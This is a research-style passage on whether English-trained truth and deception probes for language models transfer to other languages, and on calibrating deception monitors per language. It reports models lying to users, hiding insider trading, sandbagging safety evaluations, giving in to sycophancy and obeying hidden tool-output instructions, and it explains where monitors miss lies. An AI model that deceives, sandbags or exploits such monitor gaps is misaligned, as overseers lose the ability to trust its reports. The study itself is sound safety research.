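$$U=\frac{A_{\text{probe}}-A_{\text{floor}}}{A_{\text{ceiling}}-A_{\text{floor}}}$$

The formula for $U$ uses a ceiling of 1 for truth probes, but a cross-lingual test could use the within-language probe's accuracy instead. If the English probe scores 0.84 on German, the transfer floor is 0.54 and the German-trained probe scores 0.94, then $U = (0.84 - 0.54) / (0.94 - 0.54) = 0.75$. The formula doesn't apply when the floor is well below chance, as in the last two rows of the table. It is also unreliable when the floor is close to the ceiling, because small errors then change $U$ a lot.

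### Baselines for deception probes

*How High Is 0.6?* examines probes that predict a user's age, gender, education and socioeconomic status from role-played conversations. These are its closest case to deception probes, which it doesn't test. The published probes scored 0.94 to 0.98, but a text classifier did almost as well (0.92 to 0.98) because the conversations were written to reveal these attributes. When the researcher trained the classifier on one model's conversations and tested it on another's, its scores fell to between 0.76 and 0.90, so it had partly learned the first model's style.

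Role-played lies could have the same problem. A similar problem occurs with sycophancy, where a model tells users what they want to hear. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026), a classifier based on word frequencies had AUROCs of 0.84 to 0.97. Activation probes scored only 0.01 to 0.03 higher for Gemma and 0.03 to 0.08 higher for Llama.

Wording explains more of a probe's performance on some datasets than on others. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025) found that a word-frequency classifier did significantly worse than the probe on its evaluation data. Deception researchers therefore need to run this baseline on their own data, in every language, with the whole prompt included. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports each probe's score minus that of its strongest baseline, which would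 be sensible here too.

### Shuffle the labels

Even with a good text baseline, a mistake in the data split could inflate the scores, and random labels can reveal this. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, trained probes on labels with no linguistic meaning to see how much a probe could learn by itself. For a cross-lingual test, the researcher would give each fact one random label, shared by all its translations, and repeat the English-to-German test. No probe can predict random labels for facts it hasn't seen, so an AUROC clearly above 0.5 would mean that facts had leaked across the split.

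Another version of this control can show whether a probe gets its score from the topic. Suppose 70% of the statements about cities are true but only 30% of those about animals, with equal numbers of each. A probe that detected only the topic would have an AUROC of 0.70 in any language. The researcher shuffles the labels within each topic, which keeps these percentages but breaks the link between each statement and its label. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles labels within positions in a model's reasoning instead of within topics. A real truth probe should do much better than a probe trained and tested on the shuffled labels.

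### Vary one thing at a time, then several

A probe may cope with German and with negation but fail on negated German. A crossed design tests each change separately and then in combination. The grid below has hypothetical AUROCs for a deception probe that a researcher trained on English role-play lies about cities, all phrased affirmatively:

| Change from the training data | English | German | Loss from language |
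|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.98 | 0.95 | 0.03 |
| New topic | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.03 |
| Negated answers ("Bhopal is not in India") | 0.93 | 0.78 | 0.15 |
| New lie format | 0.85 | 0.81 | 0.04 |
| All three | 0.78 | 0.60 | 0.18 |

The whole grid shows that most of the loss in German comes from negation. A researcher who ran only the top row would conclude that the probe transfers almost perfectly. One who compared only the English score in the top row with the German score in the bottom row would find a loss of 0.38 and might attribute all of it to German, although more than half of it also occurs in English.

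A truth probe needs the same grid without the row for lie format. That row is very important for deception probes because Natarajan and colleagues found that the wording of the training prompts explained most of the variation in performance. *Scaling Trends for Lie Detector Oversight in Preference Learning* (2026) shows the effect of changing the dataset but not the language. Its detectors for Qwen models, trained on MASK and tested on DolusChat, flagged more than 30% of truthful responses when they caught 90% of lies.

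Each cell needs its own within-language probe and text baseline, because negated German lies may be harder for any probe to detect. Honest and deceptive responses in a cell should also come from similar prompts, unlike in *Rift*.

A fall in AUROC from 0.99 to 0.96 represents a larger loss of separation between the classes than a fall from 0.70 to 0.67, even though both are drops of 0.03. If the pattern across cells matters, the researcher should also compare the distance between the two classes' average scores, divided by the spread of scores within each class.

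### How many facts a test needs

If a probe classifies a share $p$ of $n$ independent items correctly, the standard error of its accuracy is

$$\text{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

If a probe scores 90% on 50 test items, the standard error of its accuracy is 4.2 percentage points, and the 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 times that, or about 8 points, either way. With 200 items the interval extends about 4 points either way, and reducing that to 3 points takes nearly 400 items.

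This formula becomes unreliable for small samples. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) found that, with 100 items, 95% intervals based on the normal approximation contained the true value only 92.5% of the time. It recommends alternatives such as the Wilson interval. For 45 correct out of 50, the Wilson interval is 79% to 96%.

Comparing the same facts in both languages makes a test more sensitive, because some facts are hard in any language. Suppose the frozen probe classifies one statement for each of 200 facts:

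| | German correct | German wrong |
|---|---|---|
| English correct | 178 | 12 |
| English wrong | 2 | 8 |

Accuracy is 95% in English and 90% in German. If the researcher treats these as separate samples, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.1 to 10.1 points, so the probe might be equally good in both languages. A paired comparison uses only the facts on which the languages disagree. If $b$ facts are correct only in English and $c$ only in German, then

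$$\text{SE}_{\text{paired}}=\frac1n\sqrt{b+c-\frac{(b-c)^2}{n}}$$

This is 1.8 points here, and the interval runs from 1.4 to 8.6 points, so the same data now provide fairly good evidence that the probe does worse in German. A researcher can compare the English probe with the German-trained probe on German statements in the same way.

A fact and its negation aren't independent test items. If the model hasn't learned where Bhopal is, the probe is likely to do poorly on both "Bhopal is in India" and "Bhopal is not in India". When the results for the two versions have a correlation of $\rho$, the standard error is $\sqrt{1+\rho}$ times the value from the formula for independent items. With 50 facts, their negations and 90% accuracy, the 95% confidence interval is ±5.9 points if the results within each pair are uncorrelated, but ±8.3 points if the probe always gets both versions right or both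 wrong. In the second case, the negations add no statistical precision, but they are still essential for testing the truth direction.

Translations of one fact are related for the same reason. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) gives an example from MGSM, a mathematics test that asks the same 250 questions in several languages. Treating all 2,500 items as independent gave a standard error of 0.86 points, and grouping the translations of each question raised it to 1.62.

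The simplest remedy is to draw whole facts at random with replacement, keeping all versions and translations of each fact together, and recalculate every score. After about 1,000 repetitions, the middle 95% of each score's results gives its 95% confidence interval. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) resamples whole questions this way because paraphrases of one question aren't independent. The method also works for AUROC and for differences between languages.

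### Choosing the languages

Languages that differ from English in one respect usually differ in others too. If a probe works in German but fails in Hindi, the cause could be the script, the more distant relationship to English, or the smaller amount of training data. Well-chosen pairs of languages make it easier to distinguish these:

| Pair | Mostly the same | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| German and Icelandic | Family and script | Amount of training data |
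| Danish and Finnish | Script and, roughly, amount of text | Family |
| Serbian in Latin and in Cyrillic letters | Every word | Script |

These comparisons aren't perfect. For example, a model may have seen more Serbian in one alphabet than in the other, and developers rarely publish how much text in each language they trained on.

The probe's training language matters too. Kyriakou and colleagues trained their main probe on French to test it on Spanish, a close relative, and on English, which is less closely related but dominates most models' training data. On answers to the same questions, the French probe's AUROC was about 0.08 lower than an English-trained probe's in English, but only 0.01 lower than a Spanish-trained probe's in Spanish. The large amount of English in the model's training data evidently didn't make up for its greater distance from French.

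*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* (2026) found that grammaticality probes for Llama-3.2-1B transferred less well from other languages than from English. A study that tests only English-trained probes could therefore overstate how much the languages share with one another. Testing each language pair in both directions would avoid this.

Testing many pairs of languages provides less evidence than it seems to, because the pairs share languages. *The Score Is Not the Structure* uses 272 ordered pairs from only 17 languages, so each language appears in 32 pairs. The paper tests whether adding one language's grammaticality direction to the model's activations has less effect in more distant languages. Treating the pairs as independent gave $p=0.0006$, while treating the 17 languages as the units gave $p=0.155$.

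Its transfer results show how hard it is to separate the causes. Transfer was worse between more distant languages (correlation −0.66), but the accuracy of within-language probes also fell with distance (−0.74), and four of the five most distant languages had probes at or below chance. Excluding those four weakened the correlation between distance and transfer to −0.47, but also removed most of the distant languages. The paper concludes that this sample can't show how much of the trend comes from the probes themselves. Measuring the effect of distance requires distant languages in which within-language probes work well.

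## What transfer shows about what a probe detects

If an English truth probe works on Hindi sentences, it must be detecting something that the model represents similarly in both languages. This could be whether a sentence is true, or another property that most true sentences in the data share. Successful transfer rules out such a property only if translation would have removed it.

### What translation removes

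Translating a sentence into Hindi removes most of its English words, spelling and word order. A probe that relied on them would probably fall to chance, so successful transfer is good evidence that a probe doesn't rely on them. But this evidence adds little for most truth probes, because *How High Is 0.6?* found that wording alone predicts the label barely better than chance on most English truth datasets.

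A probe that transfers between languages may still be detecting a meaning-level correlate of truth or lying, which is a property that depends on what a text says rather than on the words it uses. A claim that sounds plausible in English usually sounds plausible in Hindi, and a claim that people often make in one language is often common in the other. An instruction to play a role also keeps its meaning in Russian, so the perfect scores in *Rift* don't show that its probe detects lies.

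### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. Before the test, a researcher thinks there is a 40% chance that the probe detects truth, a 30% chance that it detects a meaning-level correlate, and a 30% chance that it detects an English surface cue. Bayes' theorem gives the updated probability of each explanation $H$ after successful transfer $T$:

$$P(H\mid T)=\frac{P(T\mid H)\,P(H)}{\sum_{H'}P(T\mid H')\,P(H')}$$

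| What the probe detects | Before the test | Chance of transfer | After success | After failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0.40 | 0.9 | 0.57 | 0.11 |
| A meaning-level correlate | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.38 | 0.16 |
| An English surface cue | 0.30 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 0.73 |

The probability that the probe detects truth rises from 0.40 to 0.57, but nearly all of the gain comes from the surface cue becoming less likely. Truth was 1.33 times as likely as the meaning-level correlate before the transfer test and is 1.5 times as likely after it. If an English wording-only baseline had already reduced the probability of the surface cue to 0.05, with the other two in the same proportion as before, successful transfer would raise the probability of truth only from 0.54 to 0.60.

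Testing more languages provides limited further evidence. Five independent successes would raise the probability that the probe detects truth to about 0.71, but the results aren't independent, because a correlate that transfers to German will probably transfer to French as well. A test that distinguishes truth from the correlate provides much stronger evidence. Suppose that, after the first success, the researcher runs a test that a truth probe would pass with a probability of 0.8 and either of the other kinds of probe with a probability of 0.1. If the probe passes, the probability that it detects truth rises from 0.57 to 0.91.

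### Labels that never disagree

In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) explains why more data of the same kind can't separate truth from a correlate. In his experiment, the system prompt gives the model a secret value, 0 or 1, and the user claims to be an ally or a rival. The model is supposed to tell allies the truth and rivals the opposite. In conversations with allies, the true value and the required answer are therefore always the same. A probe trained only on these conversations could be detecting either one, a situation Jayabahu calls perfect aliasing.

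In one experiment, Gemma-2-9B was trained with rewards until it lied to rivals every time. At the final layer, a truth probe fitted on conversations with allies had an AUROC of 0.006 on conversations with rivals. This low score wasn't evidence that the information had gone, because a probe fitted on both kinds of conversation scored 1.000 on the same activations. However, the mixed probe had about twice as many training examples, and the secret value was written in the prompt, so the probe may have detected only a copy of that value.

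Translating every ally conversation into Hindi wouldn't have helped, because the true value and the required answer would still have been the same on every item. More generally, if truth and a correlate have identical labels on all the English items and their translations, the probe's AUROC is the same whether it is scored as a detector of truth or of the correlate. Transfer is then evidence for truth over the correlate only if there was some reason to expect truth to transfer better.

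### Grammaticality probes transfer too

The result of the worked example depends heavily on the 0.8 chance that a meaning-level correlate would transfer. Research on other properties suggests this chance should be fairly high. Directions for topic, sentiment and negation are similar across languages, and probes for grammaticality transfer to some extent even though languages have different grammars.

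*Implicit Representations of Grammaticality in Language Models* trained a probe on 50,000 English sentences and on damaged copies of them, in which a script had inserted, deleted or shuffled a few words. The researchers then applied it to sentences in six other languages that people had judged for acceptability or that came in grammatical and ungrammatical versions. For Gemma-2-9B, the results were:

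| Language | English-trained probe, AUROC | Model's probability for the sentence, AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Swedish | 0.83 | 0.66 |
| Dutch | 0.73 | 0.63 |
| Italian | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Japanese | 0.70 | 0.59 |
| Chinese | 0.67 | 0.58 |
| Russian | 0.65 | 0.47 |

*Linear representations of grammaticality in neural language models* used mass-mean probes and tested transfer from English to German, French, Russian, Hebrew and Mandarin. A probe counted as successful if it did significantly better than probes with shuffled labels, by at least five percentage points. English probes succeeded almost as often as within-language probes in the Llama models, but much less often in OLMo-7B and Qwen3-4B. Accuracy was modest even without a change of language, with successful within-language probes averaging 61.4% outside English.

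These scores are lower than those of truth probes on German, but the tests are too different for a direct comparison. The scores do show that probes for properties other than truth can also transfer across languages.

Both papers use tests in English, rather than transfer, to show that their probes detect grammar. "Implicit Representations" tested its probe on grammatical sentences that differed in plausibility, and the probe separated them less well than the model's probabilities did. The mass-mean study trained probes on improbable grammatical sentences and probable ungrammatical ones, so that a probe for probability would learn the wrong rule. This reduced accuracy by at most 3.2 percentage points. These tests are better evidence of what the probes detect than the results in other languages are.

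The same study tested whether probes for other properties of sentences also detect grammaticality. Of its 26 datasets, 11 contained Marks and Tegmark's true and false statements, and the rest covered properties such as plausibility and vividness. Probes trained on these datasets succeeded on 11.5% of the grammaticality tests, compared with 55.9% for probes trained on other grammatical contrasts. The properties are mostly distinct, but some of these probes evidently detect a more general property, the acceptability of a sentence, which could also transfer.

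### Failures that translation would leave in place

A probe that transfers between languages can still fail in English when the true answer violates an instruction. von Klinski and colleagues trained one probe on affirmative and negated statements about cities and Spanish words, the kind of data Bürger and colleagues had used. They then asked Llama 3.3 70B questions such as "What is 7+6?" and told it to give the answer in square brackets. The correct answer appeared in round brackets and the wrong one in square brackets. The probe had an AUROC of 0.07, so it nearly always scored the wrong answer as more truthful. A version adapted to conversations did hardly better, at 0.105.

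The same probe passed a test designed to identify probes that detect probable text, with an AUROC of 0.98. The prompt contained example questions with wrong answers and a scoring rule that rewarded them, which made the model more likely to give a wrong answer to the next question. Probability is therefore a poor explanation for what this probe detects, and compliance with instructions is a better one. Nobody seems to have run the bracket test in German, but a translated version would create the same conflict between truth and compliance.

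Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested more kinds of truth. They trained probes on Llama-3.3-70B with statements that were true by definition, as matters of fact, by logic, within a fictional world, or as judgements about ethical behaviour. Probes trained on any one of these generalised well to the others. They failed on two kinds of lies, with AUROCs of about 0.55:

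- **Sycophantic lies.** The model first answers a science or maths question without any pressure. Then a user who claims to be an expert asks the same question and states a preferred answer. If the model abandons its original answer for the user's, this counts as a lie. In the matching honest example, the user's biography and the question are the same, but the model keeps its answer.
- **Expectation-inverted lies.** The prompt asks the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. The user now expects false statements, so the researchers label true statements as lies.

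A probe that detected literal truth should get the expectation-inverted examples backwards and score near 0. A score of about 0.55 suggests that these probes detected neither literal truth nor what the user expected. The labels are also disputable, since a user who asks for falsehoods and gets a true statement hasn't obviously been deceived. The sycophantic lies are more troubling because they involve no role-play and resemble what models do in ordinary use.

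Sycophancy depends on meaning rather than on English wording. If an English probe fails to detect when the model gives in to an English-speaking expert, there is little reason to expect it to do better when the expert speaks Spanish, even if it classifies plain Spanish statements perfectly.

### Misleading statements that are true

Even a perfect truth probe would miss deception that contains no false statement. *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception* (Berger, 2026) gives the example of Samuel Bronston, who was under oath when a lawyer asked whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. Bronston replied that his company had once had an account in Zurich. This was true, but it falsely suggested that he had never had a personal account.

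Berger wrote 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a lie and a misleading answer that isn't false. For a question about what hippopotamuses eat, the misleading answer is that most African predators hunt medium-sized prey. He trained truth probes on three models using ordinary true and false statements, then had the models process all the answers. The table gives the share of each kind of answer that the probes flagged as deceptive:

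| Model and training data | Lies | Misleading truths | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, statements alone | 84% | 54% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, statements as answers to questions | 84% | 74% | 7% |
| Mistral-7B, statements alone | 79% | 57% | 28% |
| Mistral-7B, statements as answers to questions | 65% | 83% | 19% |
| Gemma-2-9B, statements alone | 84% | 47% | 18% |
| Gemma-2-9B, statements as answers to questions | 80% | 64% | 5% |

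The probes trained on statements alone missed about half of the misleading truths, but flagged them more than twice as often as honest answers, which a probe that detects only truth shouldn't do. Training and testing on answers to questions made the difference larger. Berger suggests that falsehoods are easier to recognise as deceptive in a dialogue. Alternatively, the probes may partly detect answers that don't address the question. The models were only processing text that Berger supplied, so they weren't deceiving anyone when the probes flagged it.

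An accurate translation of Bronston's reply is still true but misleading. A truth probe trained on English that transfers perfectly to German should therefore miss such replies in German too.

### One direction or several added together

Ying and colleagues also trained a single linear probe on all their kinds of data together, and it did well on each kind. They conclude that general truth directions exist and that training on one kind of data often fails to find them. The direction this probe found can't represent literal truth alone, because true statements count as lies in one of the training sets.

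There is a less interesting explanation for such a result. Suppose each dataset $i$ has its own truth vector $t_i$ and its own probe $w_i$, and no probe responds to another dataset's truth vector. The sum of the probes still works on every dataset, because for each dataset $j$

$$\Big(\sum_i w_i\Big)^{\!\top} t_j = w_j^\top t_j$$

Something similar seems to happen with probes for correct answers. In *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025) trained such probes on seven datasets. The probes transferred between similar collections of factual questions but generally failed to transfer between different tasks, such as factual questions and maths problems. A probe trained on all seven datasets did about as well as the sum of seven separate probes. Leaving one dataset out of training substantially reduced performance on that dataset.

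A probe trained on many languages could learn a sum of language-specific directions, so it could work in all of them without having found a shared direction. A better test is to train on all the languages but one and test on the one left out.

Ying and colleagues accept that their general direction may be a combination of narrower ones. When they added a general direction to Llama-3.1-8B's activations, the model's preference for correct answers fell slightly, whereas adding most of the narrower directions strengthened it. The general direction may therefore help detect lies even though the model doesn't use it to produce true answers.

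They also found a measure that predicts transfer almost perfectly. It compares two probes $w_A$ and $w_B$ using the covariance $\Sigma$ of the test activations:

$$\cos_\Sigma(w_A,w_B)=\frac{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_B}{\sqrt{w_A^\top\Sigma\,w_A}\,\sqrt{w_B^\top\Sigma\,w_B}}$$

This measure explained 98% of the variation in AUROC between pairs of datasets ($R^2=0.98$), while the ordinary cosine explained 56%. The result is less surprising because the measure equals the correlation between the two probes' scores on the test data. If a German-trained probe classifies German sentences almost perfectly, an English-trained probe that gives those sentences closely matching scores must also do well.

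This is a good reason for cross-lingual tests to compare probes by the correlation between their scores on the same German sentences rather than by the angle between their weights. But a high correlation doesn't show what the probes detect, because the scores of two probes that detect plausibility would also be correlated.

### What successful transfer does support

Transfer is better evidence about whether the model represents the property in a shared way across languages. An English probe should work in Hindi if the model has a common representation of truth, but would almost certainly fail if the truth directions for the two languages were unrelated. The more distant the languages, the harder it is to explain success by shared words or spelling.

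Detectors for wrong answers often fail this test. Alansari and colleagues suggest that changing the language hurts their detectors more than changing the dataset because it disturbs the activations more. In Ministral and Qwen2.5, the activations changed from layer to layer in almost the same way on both Arabic datasets, but less similarly when the language changed. Because these detectors fail, a truth probe that passes is evidence of a property shared across languages, though that property may not be truth.

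The choice of statements can also make transfer stronger evidence that a probe detects truth. The negated statements in Bürger and colleagues' German test help in this way, and so could claims that are common in one language but not in the other. In South Korea, for example, many people have believed that sleeping in a closed room with an electric fan running can kill you. A probe that detected how common a claim is would tend to score this one as truer in Korean than in English. If a test with many such claims reduced a correlate's chance of transfer from 0.8 to 0.3, successful transfer in the worked example would raise the probability that the probe detects truth to 0.75 instead of 0.57.

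### Why failure abroad doesn't refute a probe in English

In the worked example, failure to transfer lowers the probability that the probe detects truth from 0.40 to 0.11. This drop is too large because the example assumes that a truth probe would transfer 90% of the time. A probe can detect truth in English and still fail in Urdu because of a threshold error, a direction error or missing information. If these problems reduced the chance of transfer to 0.5 for a truth probe and 0.45 for a probe that detects a meaning-level correlate, failure would lower the probability of truth only from 0.40 to 0.31. If a wording-only baseline had also reduced the probability that the probe detects a surface cue to 0.05 beforehand, the probability of truth would fall only from 0.54 to 0.50.

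Changing the dataset within English has the same effect. In *The Confidence Manifold*, probes for correct answers that worked well on TruthfulQA averaged between 0.39 and 0.66 on three other datasets, depending on the model. The paper describes the failure as "one of orientation, not of absence", because training on several datasets together improved the results, though only slightly for the GPT-2 models. Such a failure doesn't show that the original probe was detecting something other than correctness on TruthfulQA. The choice of layer can also cause poor transfer, as it did when Poulis and colleagues tested early-layer probes on negated statements.

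The within-language probe used as the ceiling can also mislead. Jayabahu gave Llama-3.1-8B 14 versions of a prompt that told it to deceive rivals. When he refitted the probe on conversations with allies for each version, its AUROC on conversations with rivals ranged from 0.08 to 1.00. A single probe fitted on another prompt scored at least 0.875 on all 14. With one version, both probes were perfect on held-out conversations with allies, but on rivals the refitted probe scored 0.08 and the other scored 0.986.

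The same could happen with languages. A German probe trained only on honest answers might do badly on German lies even if an English probe would do well on them. A researcher who saw only the German probe's result could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't represent the truth when it lies in German. The training data for both probes should therefore include cases where truth and its likely correlates don't match.

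What a well-controlled failure does count against is the claim that the probe has found a direction for truth that works in every language.

### Tests within the target language

A probe can detect a mixture of truth and familiarity, meaning how common a claim is, and only one part may transfer. Ruling out correlates in English and then showing that the probe transfers is therefore not enough to show that it detects truth in both languages. Suppose truth moves the English score by 2 in either direction, familiarity moves it by 1, and the standard deviation is 0.5, as in the earlier examples. Suppose also that in Hindi the truth part disappears but the familiarity part stays the same.

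| Test statements | English AUROC | Hindi AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| True claims are familiar, false ones are not | 1.000 | 0.998 |
| False claims are familiar, true ones are not | 0.998 | 0.002 |

This probe passes both tests in English and looks almost perfect on ordinary Hindi statements, but it gets common misconceptions in Hindi almost entirely backwards. Tests that set truth against its correlates therefore have to be run in the target language as well. Four kinds of test item would separate the main possibilities, and the table lists which of them a probe should flag, depending on what it detects:

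| Item in the target language | Falsehood | Intent to mislead | Unfamiliar claims | Role-play instruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common misconception, presented as a plain statement | Yes | No | No | No |
| Honest answer in a role-play | No | No | No | Yes |
| Lie without role-play | Yes | Yes | Usually | No |
| Misleading truth | No | Yes | No | No |

Translations of TruthfulQA are a good source of common misconceptions if the researcher keeps only those that the model rejects when asked neutrally in the target language. Pairing each misconception with a little-known true statement on the same topic would make a bias toward familiar claims easy to see.

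**Honest role-play.** The true and false answers should follow the same role-play prompt. In English, this greatly affected some of the probes that von Klinski and colleagues tested. One had an AUROC of 0.90 when each answer followed its original prompt, but 0.33 when both followed the prompt for the false answer. The AUROC of the probe trained on true and false statements in a conversation format barely changed, from 0.90 to 0.89.

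In *Position*, Gupta, Nutter and colleagues (2026) tested whether two existing deception probes for Llama-3.3-70B raised false alarms on harmless falsehoods. The model responded sarcastically, played a game of giving wrong answers, or recited an actor's line. The probes flagged 87% to 100% of these responses, although none were meant to deceive the user.

When the task was to translate a deceptive line into Spanish, the probes flagged fewer than 36% of the responses. The probes may have detected that translation is an honest task, or they may work less well on Spanish text. Rates were also below 36% when the model paraphrased deceptive lines in English, so Spanish is unlikely to be the whole explanation. Having the model play an actor reciting the same lines in Spanish would help settle this, since the English version of that task produced many false alarms.

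The sycophancy test by Ying and colleagues would be a good model for studying lies without role-play, because its honest and dishonest examples have nearly identical prompts. To run it in another language, a researcher would first need the model's unpressured answer in that language, and then a native speaker's version of the biography and the stated preference. A probe that detects role-play instructions would have nothing to detect in these prompts. Spontaneous deception like that studied in *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* would serve the same purpose.

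**Misleading truths.** Testing a probe on true but misleading answers shows whether it detects falsehood or intent to mislead, so the desired result depends on the probe's purpose. The model should choose the misleading answer itself, which not every model can do reliably. When Berger asked for a misleading but true answer and gave two examples, Gemma-2-9B chose such an answer for 74 of the 97 questions and Mistral-7B for 22. A native speaker needs to check that the translated answer still suggests something false. The test should include true answers that are irrelevant but not misleading, since a probe that only detects a failure to address the question would flag those too.

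## Using an English-trained probe as a monitor in other languages

A deception monitor scores each of a model's responses and flags those whose score passes a threshold. The operator then acts on each flagged response, perhaps by blocking or reading it. To do this, the operator needs a fixed threshold and must know, for every language the model will be used in, what share of honest responses the monitor flags and what share of lies it misses. A good AUROC doesn't provide these error rates.

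*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) shows that a probe with a high AUROC can still perform poorly at a fixed alarm threshold. One of the paper's probes predicted whether an AI agent would obey a malicious instruction hidden in a tool's output. Its AUROC over individual attempts was 0.92, but at a threshold meant to keep false alarms below 5%, it caught none of the 38 test cases in which the agent obeyed.

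### A threshold from English chat

The best-known deception monitor is from *Detecting Strategic Deception with Linear Probes* (Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai et al., 2025). They trained linear probes on Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct with two datasets, one built from contrasting instructions to be honest or deceptive and the other from responses to simple role-play scenarios. They then tested the probes in more realistic settings, including one where the model concealed insider trading and another where it deliberately underperformed on a safety evaluation. AUROCs ranged from 0.96 to 0.999.

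With a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary chat responses, the probe caught 95% to 99% of the deceptive responses. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues still don't consider this good enough for a robust defence. The probe sometimes flags a response because it is about deception, even though the model isn't deceiving anyone.

The ordinary chat consists of responses to Alpaca, a collection of English instructions, so the 1% rate applies to everyday English requests. It may not hold even for other English text. In *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026), a lie-detection probe flagged 43.0% of Qwen3-32B's truthful responses about politically sensitive topics in China, but 3.2% of Qwen3-VL-8B's.

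### What a shift costs

Suppose honest English responses score 0 on average and deceptive ones score 4, both with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 2.33 then flags 1% of honest responses and catches 95% of deceptive ones. If another language raises every score by 1, false alarms rise to 9.2%. If it lowers every score by 1, detection falls to 75%.

| Change from English | False alarms per 10,000 honest responses | Lies missed per 100 | AUROC |
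|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99 | 5 | 0.998 |
| All scores rise by 1 | 918 | 0 | 0.998 |
| All scores fall by 1 | 4 | 25 | 0.998 |
| Only deceptive scores fall by 1 | 99 | 25 | 0.983 |

The false alarms matter more when lies are rare. If one response in 1,000 is deceptive, about 9% of the English alarms are correct. If all scores are 1 higher, only about 1% of alarms are correct, and reviewers may well stop reading them.

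### Do real scores shift like this?

The closest evidence comes from probes for harmful requests. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) took the average difference between harmful and harmless prompts in ten well-resourced languages and used it to score prompts in 13 others, in three models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The AUROC was above 0.85 in most languages. But in the six languages with the least data, which include Swahili and Khmer, harmful prompts tended to score lower, and thresholds from the well-resourced languages often worked badly, especially for Qwen and Llama. Choosing a new threshold with one or two labelled examples of each class often helped.

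Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, object that the harmless prompts in such tests are too easy to recognise. They trained probes on English and tested them in nine other languages, first with harmless prompts from Alpaca and then with XSTest, whose safe requests resemble dangerous ones in wording. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the AUROCs included:

| Language | Easy harmless prompts | Look-alike harmless prompts |
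|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 |
| Spanish | 1.000 | 0.990 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 |
| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 |

Changing the threshold wouldn't fix the Amharic result, because the harmful and harmless scores overlap almost completely. The cause is less clear, because the two columns use probes from different layers and there are no within-language probes to show whether the information is missing. A small model also did all the translation, and one wrong word can erase the difference between a safe request and the dangerous one it resembles. Balani and Panda checked translation quality by translating the prompts back into English. Telugu and Vietnamese scored about the same, yet the AUROC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and only 0.019 in Vietnamese.

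For a deception monitor, the equivalent of a look-alike prompt is an honest answer about fraud or within a role-play. Setting the threshold on everyday chat won't show how often the monitor flags such answers.

### A separate threshold for each language

The easiest remedy is to collect ordinary responses in each language and set the threshold at the score that only 1% of them exceed. The responses need no labels if nearly all of them are honest. In the example, if a language raises every score by 1, the threshold becomes 3.33, which restores the English error rates.

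The sample has to be large enough. Suppose the threshold is the highest score among $m$ honest responses. The true false positive rate exceeds $\alpha$ only if all $m$ scores happen to fall below the level that a share $\alpha$ of honest responses exceeds, and the probability of that is $(1-\alpha)^m$. Keeping this probability at or below $\delta$ requires

$$m\ge\frac{\ln\delta}{\ln(1-\alpha)}$$

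Gao uses this formula to decide whether a monitor has enough data to set any threshold. Being 95% confident that the rate is at most 5% requires 59 independent honest responses, and being 95% confident that it is at most 1% requires 299. To be 95% confident about 20 languages at once, a developer could divide the 5% chance of error equally among them, which raises the requirement for the 1% rate to 597 responses per language.

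With a small sample, the monitor also catches fewer lies. In the English example, the highest of 299 honest scores is typically about 2.83, and with the threshold set there, the monitor catches 88% of lies instead of 95%. A larger sample lets the developer use a lower threshold with the same confidence.

The guarantee applies only to responses like those in the calibration sample. In Gao's agent tests, a threshold meant to allow at most 10% false alarms produced 18.7% on new tasks. If the calibration and test cases had come from the same distribution, a rate that high would occur only about 0.2% of the time. Hindi responses about cooking could similarly be a poor sample for calibrating a monitor of Hindi financial advice.

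Honest text also can't be used to measure how many lies the monitor misses. If scores fall only on deceptive responses, the developer sees the same honest scores as in English and has no reason to change the threshold, even though the monitor now misses 25 lies in 100. Measuring the miss rate requires lies that the model told in the target language.

Undetected lies in the sample can lower the detection rate. If 1% of the supposedly honest responses are deceptive, the score that 1% of the sample exceeds rises from 2.33 to about 2.96, and the detection rate falls to about 85%.

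### Centring, pooled training and translation

Centring, or subtracting each language's mean activation, has much the same effect as changing a linear probe's threshold, but it can't correct a change in the spread of scores. If honest Hindi scores had the right mean but a standard deviation of 1.3, the false positive rate would still be 3.7% after centring. Setting the threshold using honest Hindi responses would bring it back to 1%.

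Centring also requires knowing which mean to subtract. In *Exploring the generalization of LLM truth directions on conversational formats*, Ichmoukhamedov and Martens (2025) centred their data separately for each topic and conversation format. They acknowledge that their probe can't classify an individual new conversation unless someone can work out the right mean for it.

Training the probe on pooled data from several languages can correct its direction as well as its threshold. This worked for probes that detect wrong answers, but a deception probe needs lies and honest responses in every language, and someone has to check what the model believes in each language. The amount of data might be manageable, since adding 256 examples from the intended use significantly improved the probes in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*.

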